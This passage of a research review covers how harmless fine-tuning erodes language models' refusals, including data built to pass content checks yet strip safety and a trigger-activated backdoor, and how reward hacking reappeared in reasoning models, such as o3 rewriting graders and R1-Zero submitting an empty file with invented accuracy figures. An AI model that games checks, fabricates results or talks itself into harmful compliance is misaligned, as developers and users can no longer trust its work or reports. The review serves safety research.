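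Guo and colleagues measure the attack success rate on a separate set of harmful requests, H, before and after training. The training loss includes no requests from H and no refusals. Two models that give identical probabilities to every answer in the training set, D, have the same loss even if one refuses everything in H and the other refuses nothing, so training does not favour the model that refuses. Refusals survive only if the changes that raise the probability of the answers in D happen not to affect them.

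He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, estimate such side effects with a first-order approximation, which works for one small training step. Let g(x, y) be the gradient of log π_θ(y | x), the direction in which a change to the weights raises that log-probability fastest. After a step of size η on the training pair (x, y), the log-probability of giving refusal r to harmful request h changes by about

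η g(x, y) · g(h, r).

If the product is negative, learning the harmless answer makes the refusal less likely. Researchers disagree mainly about why this happens and whether it takes unusual training examples.

### The opening words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After an opening like this, even a model without safety training is likely to continue harmlessly. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma 7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4%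 to 1.0%.

They also compared the probabilities that the base and safety-trained models gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than over the rest. If something disturbs those first tokens, little remains to stop the model from continuing with the harmful answer.

Chat models learn stock openings for helpful answers, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", as well as for refusals. Training examples for a specific task often begin directly with the answer instead. The model gives these direct openings a low probability, so the loss and the resulting updates are largest at the first tokens. The researchers hypothesize that these large updates also disrupt the openings of refusals, even when the training data is harmless.

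The timing fits this explanation. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a dataset of summarised conversations, raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten steps and to 25.5% after more than 600. On a dataset for turning questions into database queries, the rate reached 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% by the end.

But refusals with a stock opening are not always fragile. The safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% of its answers to harmful requests with "I am unable", yet its attack success rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% after training on Samsum. Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, so it is unclear whether the model or the learning rate kept the increase small.

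### Which harmless examples do the damage

He et al. asked whether some harmless examples affect the model similarly to harmful ones. They paired each of ten harmful requests with a harmful answer and a safe one. Using gradients from the first ten tokens of each answer, they ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how far training on them would push Llama-2-7B-Chat towards the harmful answers and away from the safe ones. They made a separate ranking by comparing the model's activations on harmless and harmful examples.

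Llama 2 initially gave harmful answers to none of 520 test requests. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 13.0% on average. The rate rose to 66.5% with the 100 examples ranked highest by gradients and to 71.0% with the 100 ranked highest by activations, compared with 65.8% for 100 openly harmful examples. Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists or mathematics problems. Harmful instructions are often lists too, which may partly explain their effect.

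Predicting the damage required measuring how much more an example resembled harmful answers than safe ones. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by gradients without using the safe answers, the lowest-ranked examples led to a rate of 53.1% and the highest-ranked to 46.6%. When they included the safe answers, the lowest-ranked examples led to a rate of only 3.8%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, extend this idea to a score for every example. They fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones, then subtract the original weights from each. This gives a "danger" direction, d, and a "safety" direction, s. An example's score is

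score(x, y) = Σ_m u_m · (d_m − s_m),

where u_m is the change that one training step on the example would make to part m of the model. They scale u_m, d_m and s_m to length one, because short answers otherwise tend to get misleadingly high scores.

They ranked Dolly examples in this way and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of five sets of 1,000. From the highest-scoring set to the lowest, the attack success rates were 71.27%, 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%. When they ranked the same data with He and colleagues' gradient method, the set ranked most dangerous had the lowest attack success rate, 3.45%. That method did order the Dolly sets correctly for Llama 3.1 8B, so its usefulness seems to depend on the model.

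The new scores transferred better to other models. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ranked the sets correctly for two larger models, with rates from 55.09% down to 7.09% for Qwen3-14B and from 28.91% down to 2.00% for Qwen3-32B. The scores are good at predicting which examples are risky, but a high score shows only that an example pushes the weights in much the same direction as harmful training, not which feature of the example is responsible.

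Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without risky examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they instead used the 100 examples that should do the least damage, according to a gradient ranking like He and colleagues', the rate still reached 52.7%. Risky examples do seem to make the loss of refusals worse.

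However, Guo and colleagues' training also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after those 100 random examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the lost safety may therefore be part of wider damage that a careful customer would notice. That damage probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% after 100 examples, while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

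### Recognising harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues argue that a model can still tell which requests are harmful after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing. If fine-tuning instead made the model forget which requests are harmful, a developer would have to teach it the distinction again.

Part of their evidence concerns how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. For each part of the model they calculate the matrix

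F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing harmful request i. The largest eigenvalue of F shows how sensitive the refusals are in the most sensitive direction. After 100 harmless examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one component of Llama's last layer. The same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. This does not show that greater sensitivity caused the loss of refusals. The gradient of a log-probability tends to be larger when the probability is low, so the value could have risen because refusals had already become unlikely.

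They also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying, and they conclude that the last layer is the main cause. But the model calculates its first word almost directly from this state, so replacing it would restore most of the preference even if the damage had occurred in an earlier layer.

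A simpler test gives better support. Starting the fine-tuned model's answers with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama given extra safety training on about 10,000 examples. In a version with only 256 extra examples, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. The phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, but it would encourage the model to refuse almost any request, so this test alone does not show that the model still recognises harm.

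Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested recognition of harmful requests more directly. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, the largest with 32 billion weights. The training datasets were Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca (programming), GSM8K (mathematics) and MedQA (medicine). In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

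For each original model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions. It scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

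The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the last of the markers that chat software adds after the request to hand the turn to the model. The model calculates its first word at this marker. Cao and colleagues measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were there. Versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, while the others kept 87%. Scores moved furthest towards the harmless side for the requests that a model went on to answer. The model still represented the harm while processing the request, but that information had less influence on the state from which it began its answer.

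These results are evidence against the idea that the model forgets what is harmful. They do not prove that the shift at the marker causes the weaker refusals, since a probe shows what information is present, not how the model uses it. The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the test's design, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other collections, versions with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% at the marker. The drop was again larger at the marker, but recognition had also weakened slightly.

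Here the safety training had worked, and later fine-tuning weakened it. Aziz and colleagues found a similar gap in low-resource languages, but in those languages the safety training had never taken full effect.

### Harmless requests that the model used to refuse

A harmless request can sound dangerous enough for a model to refuse it. If a customer trains the model to answer such requests, the model may learn to refuse less in general. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding alarming keywords to harmless instructions while keeping the harmless answers.

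When the researchers placed four keywords together at the end, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 94% of the instructions. When they scattered the same keywords through the text, it refused 91%. After fine-tuning on the harmless answers, 5% of the model's responses to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase in the first case, compared with 69% in the second. The researchers suggest that the model could learn to ignore keywords in a fixed place, whereas scattered keywords forced a broader change. With a single scattered keyword, the model initially refused 33% of the instructions, and 11% of its responses to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase after fine-tuning. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the difference between 5% and 69% is large.

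They then used an automated search to rewrite whole instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them. A safety classifier flagged none of the resulting training data as harmful. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on this data raised the average harmfulness of its answers to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca instructions. In a separate comparison, they made four versions of the same 100 examples, changing the instructions but not the answers. As the model's initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 88% across the versions, its harmfulness score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03.

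This mechanism explains how a dataset can pass a content check and still seriously damage a model's safety, but it probably does not explain the 2023 results, because the model rarely refuses ordinary instructions. Even among 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' method, it initially refused only 2%. The mechanism may matter more for customers in fields such as medicine or computer security, where legitimate questions often sound dangerous.

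### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Several of these explanations describe the same failure at different levels. If safety training acts mainly on the opening words of a response, weakening the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, just before the first word, would be enough to undo that training. Examples that push the model towards harmful answers would weaken the link faster, as would examples that train it to answer where it once refused. The ranking by He and colleagues also worked better when it used gradients from the opening tokens.

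The studies disagree about where in the model the change happens. Guo and colleagues place it mainly in the last layer. Cao and colleagues found that versions with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and in five of eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. The evidence for an earlier start is stronger, because Guo and colleagues' test of the last layer would show a large effect wherever the change began.

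The results also differ on when refusals fail. In the 2024 experiments on Llama 2, most of the damage came in the first ten steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly and saw refusals decline slowly, then collapse after the weights had moved far in the danger direction. They used a very low learning rate to make the changes easier to follow, which may explain the delay.

The most important disagreement is over how much ordinary data weakens refusals. In Cao and colleagues' study, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all seven chat models in the main test, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after training on general instructions or programming examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained the same model on a cleaned version of Alpaca and saw almost no change. The studies used different versions of the data, different training settings and different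 scoring, so the cause of the disagreement is hard to identify.

Findings on mathematics data also conflict. Luxi He and colleagues found that random mathematics examples did more damage than random general instructions. In Cao and colleagues' tests, however, GSM8K weakened refusals in only one of eight models, and in the 2024 experiments it raised Llama 2's attack success rate only from 1.5% to 3.3%. A dataset's subject is therefore a poor guide to its risk unless the training settings are also known. Changing only the random seed shifted the rate of harmful compliance by up to 26 points in Cao and colleagues' study.

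### Reasoning training as a special case

Developers make some reasoning models by training a finished chat model further on mathematics, science or code. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that this can remove refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. They gave 313 harmful requests to reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and to the chat models they were made from. Attack success rates were below 5% for the chat models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. Their judge applied a lower threshold for harm than the judge in Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

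Many of the reasoning models generated justifications for answering harmful requests, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Such reasoning appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the cases where the model complied, depending on the model, so it does not explain all of the loss of safety.

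The models could usually identify the requests as harmful. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, they had identified the harm in their chain of thought, and when asked directly, they classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. This fits the idea of a broken link between recognising harm and refusing. But in s1.1-7B, a model trained on 1,000 reasoning examples, the internal signal of harm also weakened as the model wrote its excuses. When Yong and Bach strengthened that signal after an excuse, the model began to refuse again.

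The excuses do not seem to be copied from the training data. Yong and Bach found none of the most common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in s1.1's training examples. Self-jailbreaking also appeared in models that had learned to reason only through reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks, without example answers to imitate.

### Repairs and their costs

*DataShield* (2026) divides the repairs into those that change the training data and those that protect or restore the model's weights. The simplest repair is to mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, so that fine-tuning also trains the model to refuse. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 of them to Alpaca when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmful answer rate fell from 31.8% without them to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. The rate was 5.5% before fine-tuning, so even the best result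 reversed less than half of the increase. Qi and colleagues did not examine how much the extra examples reduced the benefit of fine-tuning.

Mixing safety examples into the training data worked better for Yong and Bach's reasoning model. A version of s1.1-7B trained with as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance. This may be because the examples showed the model how to reason from a harmful request to a refusal, which was the step where the failure occurred.

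Filtering the data is an alternative. Fine-tuning on the examples that Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored lowest did little damage, even to Qwen3-32B. However, a customer would lose the removed examples, some of which may be the most useful for the task. Calculating the scores also requires access to the model's weights and a copy of the model trained on harmful answers. A content check is easier, but it would not flag harmless examples.

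The 2024 study of opening words proposes a constraint on the updates themselves. For token t of a training answer, it multiplies the usual gradient by

w_t = 2σ(β_t[log π_aligned(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t)]),

where both probabilities depend on the request and the earlier tokens, and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. The weight w_t begins at 1 and shrinks as the tuned model gives the token more probability than the original did. A larger β_t makes it shrink sooner. Qi and colleagues used large values for the first five tokens and a small one for the rest, which protects the opening while leaving the model freer to learn the task.

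On Samsum, constrained fine-tuning held Llama 2's attack success rate to 3.2%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the summary score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. The loss in performance was larger for mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 25.5% to 41.7%, but constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 37.4%, losing about a quarter of the gain. Gemma lost no accuracy on GSM8K, but ordinary fine-tuning had hardly weakened its refusals.

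Another way to limit the updates is LoRA, a common and cheap method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Guo and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on Alpaca:

| Model | Training examples | Attack success rate, full fine-tuning | Attack success rate, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 63.6% | 4.5% |
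| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 | 57.9% | 9.1% |

LoRA also preserved general knowledge much better. It reduces the risk but does not remove it. Its protection weakened with more data, and most of the fine-tuned versions in which Cao and colleagues found weaker refusals were made with LoRA.

A developer can also strengthen refusals before anyone fine-tunes the model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on artificial answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. Later harmless fine-tuning weakened the model's safety less, though its score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. This helped against attacks that supply the opening of an answer, so it might also protect against fine-tuning,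 but this result doesn't establish that. Removing dangerous material from the pre-training data would make developers less reliant on refusals.

Restoring refusals after fine-tuning can take very little data. Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Most general test scores hardly changed, but one version of Llama lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. A model that refused too much could also score 0%, so developers would need to test it on harmless requests too. They would also have to repeat the repair after each new round of fine-tuning.

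These repairs have been tested on older models than the ones people now use. Qi and colleagues tested the constraint on Llama 2 and an early Gemma, and Guo and colleagues tested LoRA and restoration on models from 2024. Filtering has been tested on Qwen3 models from 2025 with up to 32 billion weights. Guo and colleagues say it remains open whether their findings apply to the largest models.

Evidence from commercial services is older still, because only the 2023 experiment among these studies used one. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and noted that it might add protections, so their figures may not describe what customers get today. A company that runs such a service can mix safety examples into the training data, constrain the training and test every tuned model before the customer uses it. Testing should catch most accidental weakening of refusals, but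 it is less reliable against sabotage. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests and to 63.3% of the same requests when they added a secret trigger. When customers download the weights and fine-tune a model themselves, the developer cannot require any of these steps.

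## How did reward hacking come back with reasoning models?

Reward hacking returned because developers trained reasoning models in a way that again rewarded cheating, not because later fine-tuning weakened a fix. Developers had seen the problem twice before, first in game-playing agents and then in chat models trained on human preferences.

### Game-playing agents

In 2016, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn reward. The reward here was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the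 same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributed the result to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. These extra rewards can change which strategy is best. In CoastRunners, circling earned more points than racing, so the agent learned to circle.

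OpenAI proposed human feedback on the agent's behaviour as one remedy, and suggested that a very small amount might have kept the boat from going in circles.

### Chat models trained on preferences

Human feedback later became a standard part of training chat models. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The chat model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the usual objective as

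maximise E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, and E is the average over requests and answers. The reference model, π_ref, is normally a copy of the chat model from before this stage. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the answers π gives. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as π gives more answers the reference model would rarely give.

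A reward model is least reliable on unusual answers, because its training data contained few of them. The second term makes such answers costly. For any two answers A and B to the same request, the model that maximises this objective satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β].

Suppose the reference model gives a meaningless answer, A, once for every 1,000 times it gives a good answer, B, and the reward model mistakenly scores A one point higher than B. If β is 0.5, the exponential factor is about 7.4, so A remains less than 1% as common as B. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so A becomes about 22 times as common as B.

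The same formula shows that the penalty can preserve cheating. If A and B get equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, even if A is a trick and B is honest. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) observed this in a setting where training without a penalty had reduced cheating. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled the reduction, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimised for a reward model's score before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

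The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and training beyond that point makes the model worse by the gold standard. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model.

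Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Its effect resembled stopping the training early, though they warned that this result might depend on the training settings. Developers could therefore limit over-optimisation by keeping the model close to its starting point, but the reward model still had errors that could be exploited.

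### Less visible, but not solved

Developers had mitigated reward hacking only in a weak sense. They had a way to limit it but no agreed measure of how often it occurred, and none seems to have announced that reward hacking in general was solved. In chat models its symptoms were mild and could be mistaken for matters of style. Wang, Tian and colleagues list excessive length, sycophancy and an authoritative tone among them.

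Some developers were more confident about one remedy, replacing the reward model with an automatic check. In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explained that DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

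Rule-based checkers were a sensible choice for mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a model trained against a checker that was a small neural network. After about 450 rounds, the checker's scores were far above those of GPT-4o, which served as an independent judge. The model had learned that a single character, such as an opening bracket, or a long run of meaningless text could pass as a correct answer. This did not happen with a rule-based checker.

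There were also early signs that automatic checks could fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the common view that verifiable rewards are less prone to hacking, but also cites work from 2024 in which hacking appeared when the KL penalty was weak. The DeepSeek claim may well hold when the check compares a number with a known answer, but it is much less secure when the check is a program the model can access.

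### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning models get much of their ability from rewards that depend only on whether an attempt passed, not on how it passed. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for this kind of training, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise.

This training also moves a model much further from its starting point. *DAPO* dropped the KL penalty, which limits that movement, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of thought has to diverge from the original, so the restriction is "not necessary". *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, sometimes left it out as well. Some of the new training thus dropped a precaution from preference training, for reasons related to ability.

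Tools allowed models to attack the checks on their work. A model that answers a mathematics question cannot alter the answer key, but a coding agent can run commands and edit files. If the tests are in the same workspace as the program, the agent may be able to read them, copy their expected outputs or rewrite them.

A small example shows why training then favours cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes 20% of the time, an exploit passes 90% of the time, and the model at first tries the exploit in only 1% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 198 of the 990 honest ones pass, as do nine of the ten exploits. Exploits are therefore 9 of the 207 passes, or 4.3%. If the model repeatedly learns to imitate the attempts that passed, the results are as follows.

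| Round | Attempts using the exploit | Attempts that pass | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 31.9% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 47.9% | 53.6% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 76.4% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 86.4% | 1.0% |

Each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by 4.5, the ratio of the exploit's 90% pass rate to the 20% pass rate of honest attempts. A developer who watched only the overall pass rate would see steady progress while the model stopped solving the task. Real training takes smaller steps, and honest attempts also improve with practice. If their pass rate rose above 90%, training would start to favour them over the exploit.

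A KL penalty would slow or stop this, depending on its strength, β. If the two strategies are treated as two answers with average rewards of 0.2 and 0.9, then under the formula for preference training, the model would use the exploit in about 4% of attempts when β is 0.5 and 92% when β is 0.1. Without a penalty, that share approaches 100%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) produced this pattern in actual training runs with a faulty checker. Over 20 rounds, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same trend. Because more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, the experiment doesn't show how cheating begins.

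### Cheating in OpenAI's reasoning models

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported reward hacking during the training of one of the company's reasoning models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model as o3-mini, which could edit both its program and the tests in its coding tasks. The model learned to rewrite grading scripts and override the functions that verified its work. This evidence matters because the cheating appeared during training, where reward could reinforce it, while most other studies examine only the finished model.

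METR, an outside organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, found similar behaviour. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which METR published in June 2025, concentrates on OpenAI's o3. On one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It wrote one that retrieved the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing mechanism so that the program seemed to run almost instantly.

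The rate of cheating depended heavily on the set of tasks. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, it cheated in roughly 30% of runs, including every run of one task. METR saw similar results with the version that OpenAI released.

METR suggests that the model cheated more on RE-Bench than on HCAST because it could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have drawn the model's attention to that option. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the agent software and detection method differed. METR's staff read unusually high-scoring RE-Bench runs and then every run in three groups of tasks, whereas on HCAST another AI model selected suspicious runs for them to read. The true ratio between the cheating rates could therefore differ from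 43, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from detection alone.

METR also tested whether o3 had misunderstood the task. It added one of four instructions to the prompt for a task about speeding up a training program, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledged that the model could probably tell this scenario was artificial.

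In a separate check, METR showed o3 its plan for the graphics processor task and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating had been acceptable. Ignorance could explain the behaviour of the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of a race, but it is a poor explanation for o3's behaviour, at least on tasks like the graphics processor one.

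### Models before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing related models is a better way to test whether reinforcement learning causes the cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with an honest solution but also shortcuts. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pre-training data. R1-Zero went straight from the base model to large-scale reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied more on supervised examples.

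| Type of task | V3, runs with an exploit | R1-Zero, runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Searching logs | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up a program | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstructing records | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall | 0.6% | 13.9% |

In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that checked submissions and worked out that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures, reasoning that a valid submission was the priority given the time available.

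The exact rates may be unreliable. Thaman gave each model ten instances of each type of task, with six scored steps in each instance, for a total of 60 steps per type. One exploit in 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%, but the lowest rate reported for V3 is 0.4%. Thaman also ran 35 chains of linked tasks on each model, but these are too few to explain a rate that low. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size, and it is the same for all four types of task.

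The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges by calling it observational. V3 went through reinforcement learning too, including rule-based checks on mathematics and code, and R1-Zero missed the supervised training that might have taught it to report a failure honestly. The gap could come from what R1-Zero's training added, what it left out, or both. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison suggestive, which seems about right.

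*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) made a closer comparison, using four pairs of open models in which developers had made the second by training the first further with reinforcement learning. It tested them in eight settings, only some of which involved code. In one, a programming problem came with a test that expected a wrong output, so a program could pass every test only by producing that output. In another, the model played a sales agent who could reach a quota only by recording an invalid sale.

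All four models cheated more after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in Olmo 3, whose earlier version had already been trained on written reasoning from two other reasoning models. DeepSeek's rate rose 56% from V3 to R1, far less than the gap Thaman found between V3 and R1-Zero. The benchmarks differ, but the smaller increase is consistent with the idea that part of Thaman's gap arose because R1-Zero's training was less varied than R1's.

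The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The larger increase in coding suggests that training was a cause, since much of it used mathematics and code. The smaller increase shows that the behaviour also spread somewhat to situations with no tests to tamper with. However, part of the increase reflects greater ability, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that some of the earlier models struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings and so couldn't cheat there.

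### Where the first exploit comes from

In the worked example, an exploit that the model never tries can never earn a reward. *Countdown-Code* examined what happens before an exploit first earns one. The task is an arithmetic puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One file contains the puzzle and another contains the test, and the model can change both. Training uses only the proxy reward, which is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. The model cheats when it earns the proxy reward without earning the true reward.

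When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight small chat models, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzle, although cheating would have earned just as much reward. Models that rarely or never tried the exploit did not learn it, despite a faulty check and a strong incentive.

They then added a common preliminary step, training the models on solutions written by a stronger model. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating, though nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. The models still hardly cheated after this step, but several quickly learned to during the reinforcement learning that followed. Qwen2.5-7B reached a cheating rate above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to zero, and some of the smallest models cheated less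 than 20% of the time.

When the researchers removed the cheating examples before repeating the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. The base model and the reward were unchanged, so this is good evidence that the examples started the behaviour and reinforcement learning amplified it. The result also suggests that reward hacking could pass from one model generation to the next when a developer trains a new model on an older one's successful answers, because some of those answers may have succeeded by cheating.

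The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, the share of passing solutions that a monitor classified as cheating rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B had cheated on the puzzles by rewriting the test, but cheating on HumanEval meant writing the visible tests' expected answers into the program, so the models apparently learned something more general than one trick. However, the models were small, the task was very simple, and agreement between the monitor and human raters was only moderate to substantial.

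### Favouring the grader over users and developers

A model might learn particular tricks, or it might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. These look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to tell the two apart. They had access to four versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

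They changed what each version believed about its grader by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference matters more. If R₁ is the rate of single quotation marks when the grader is said to prefer them, and R₂ is the rate when the leadership is, then the measure is

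Δ = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

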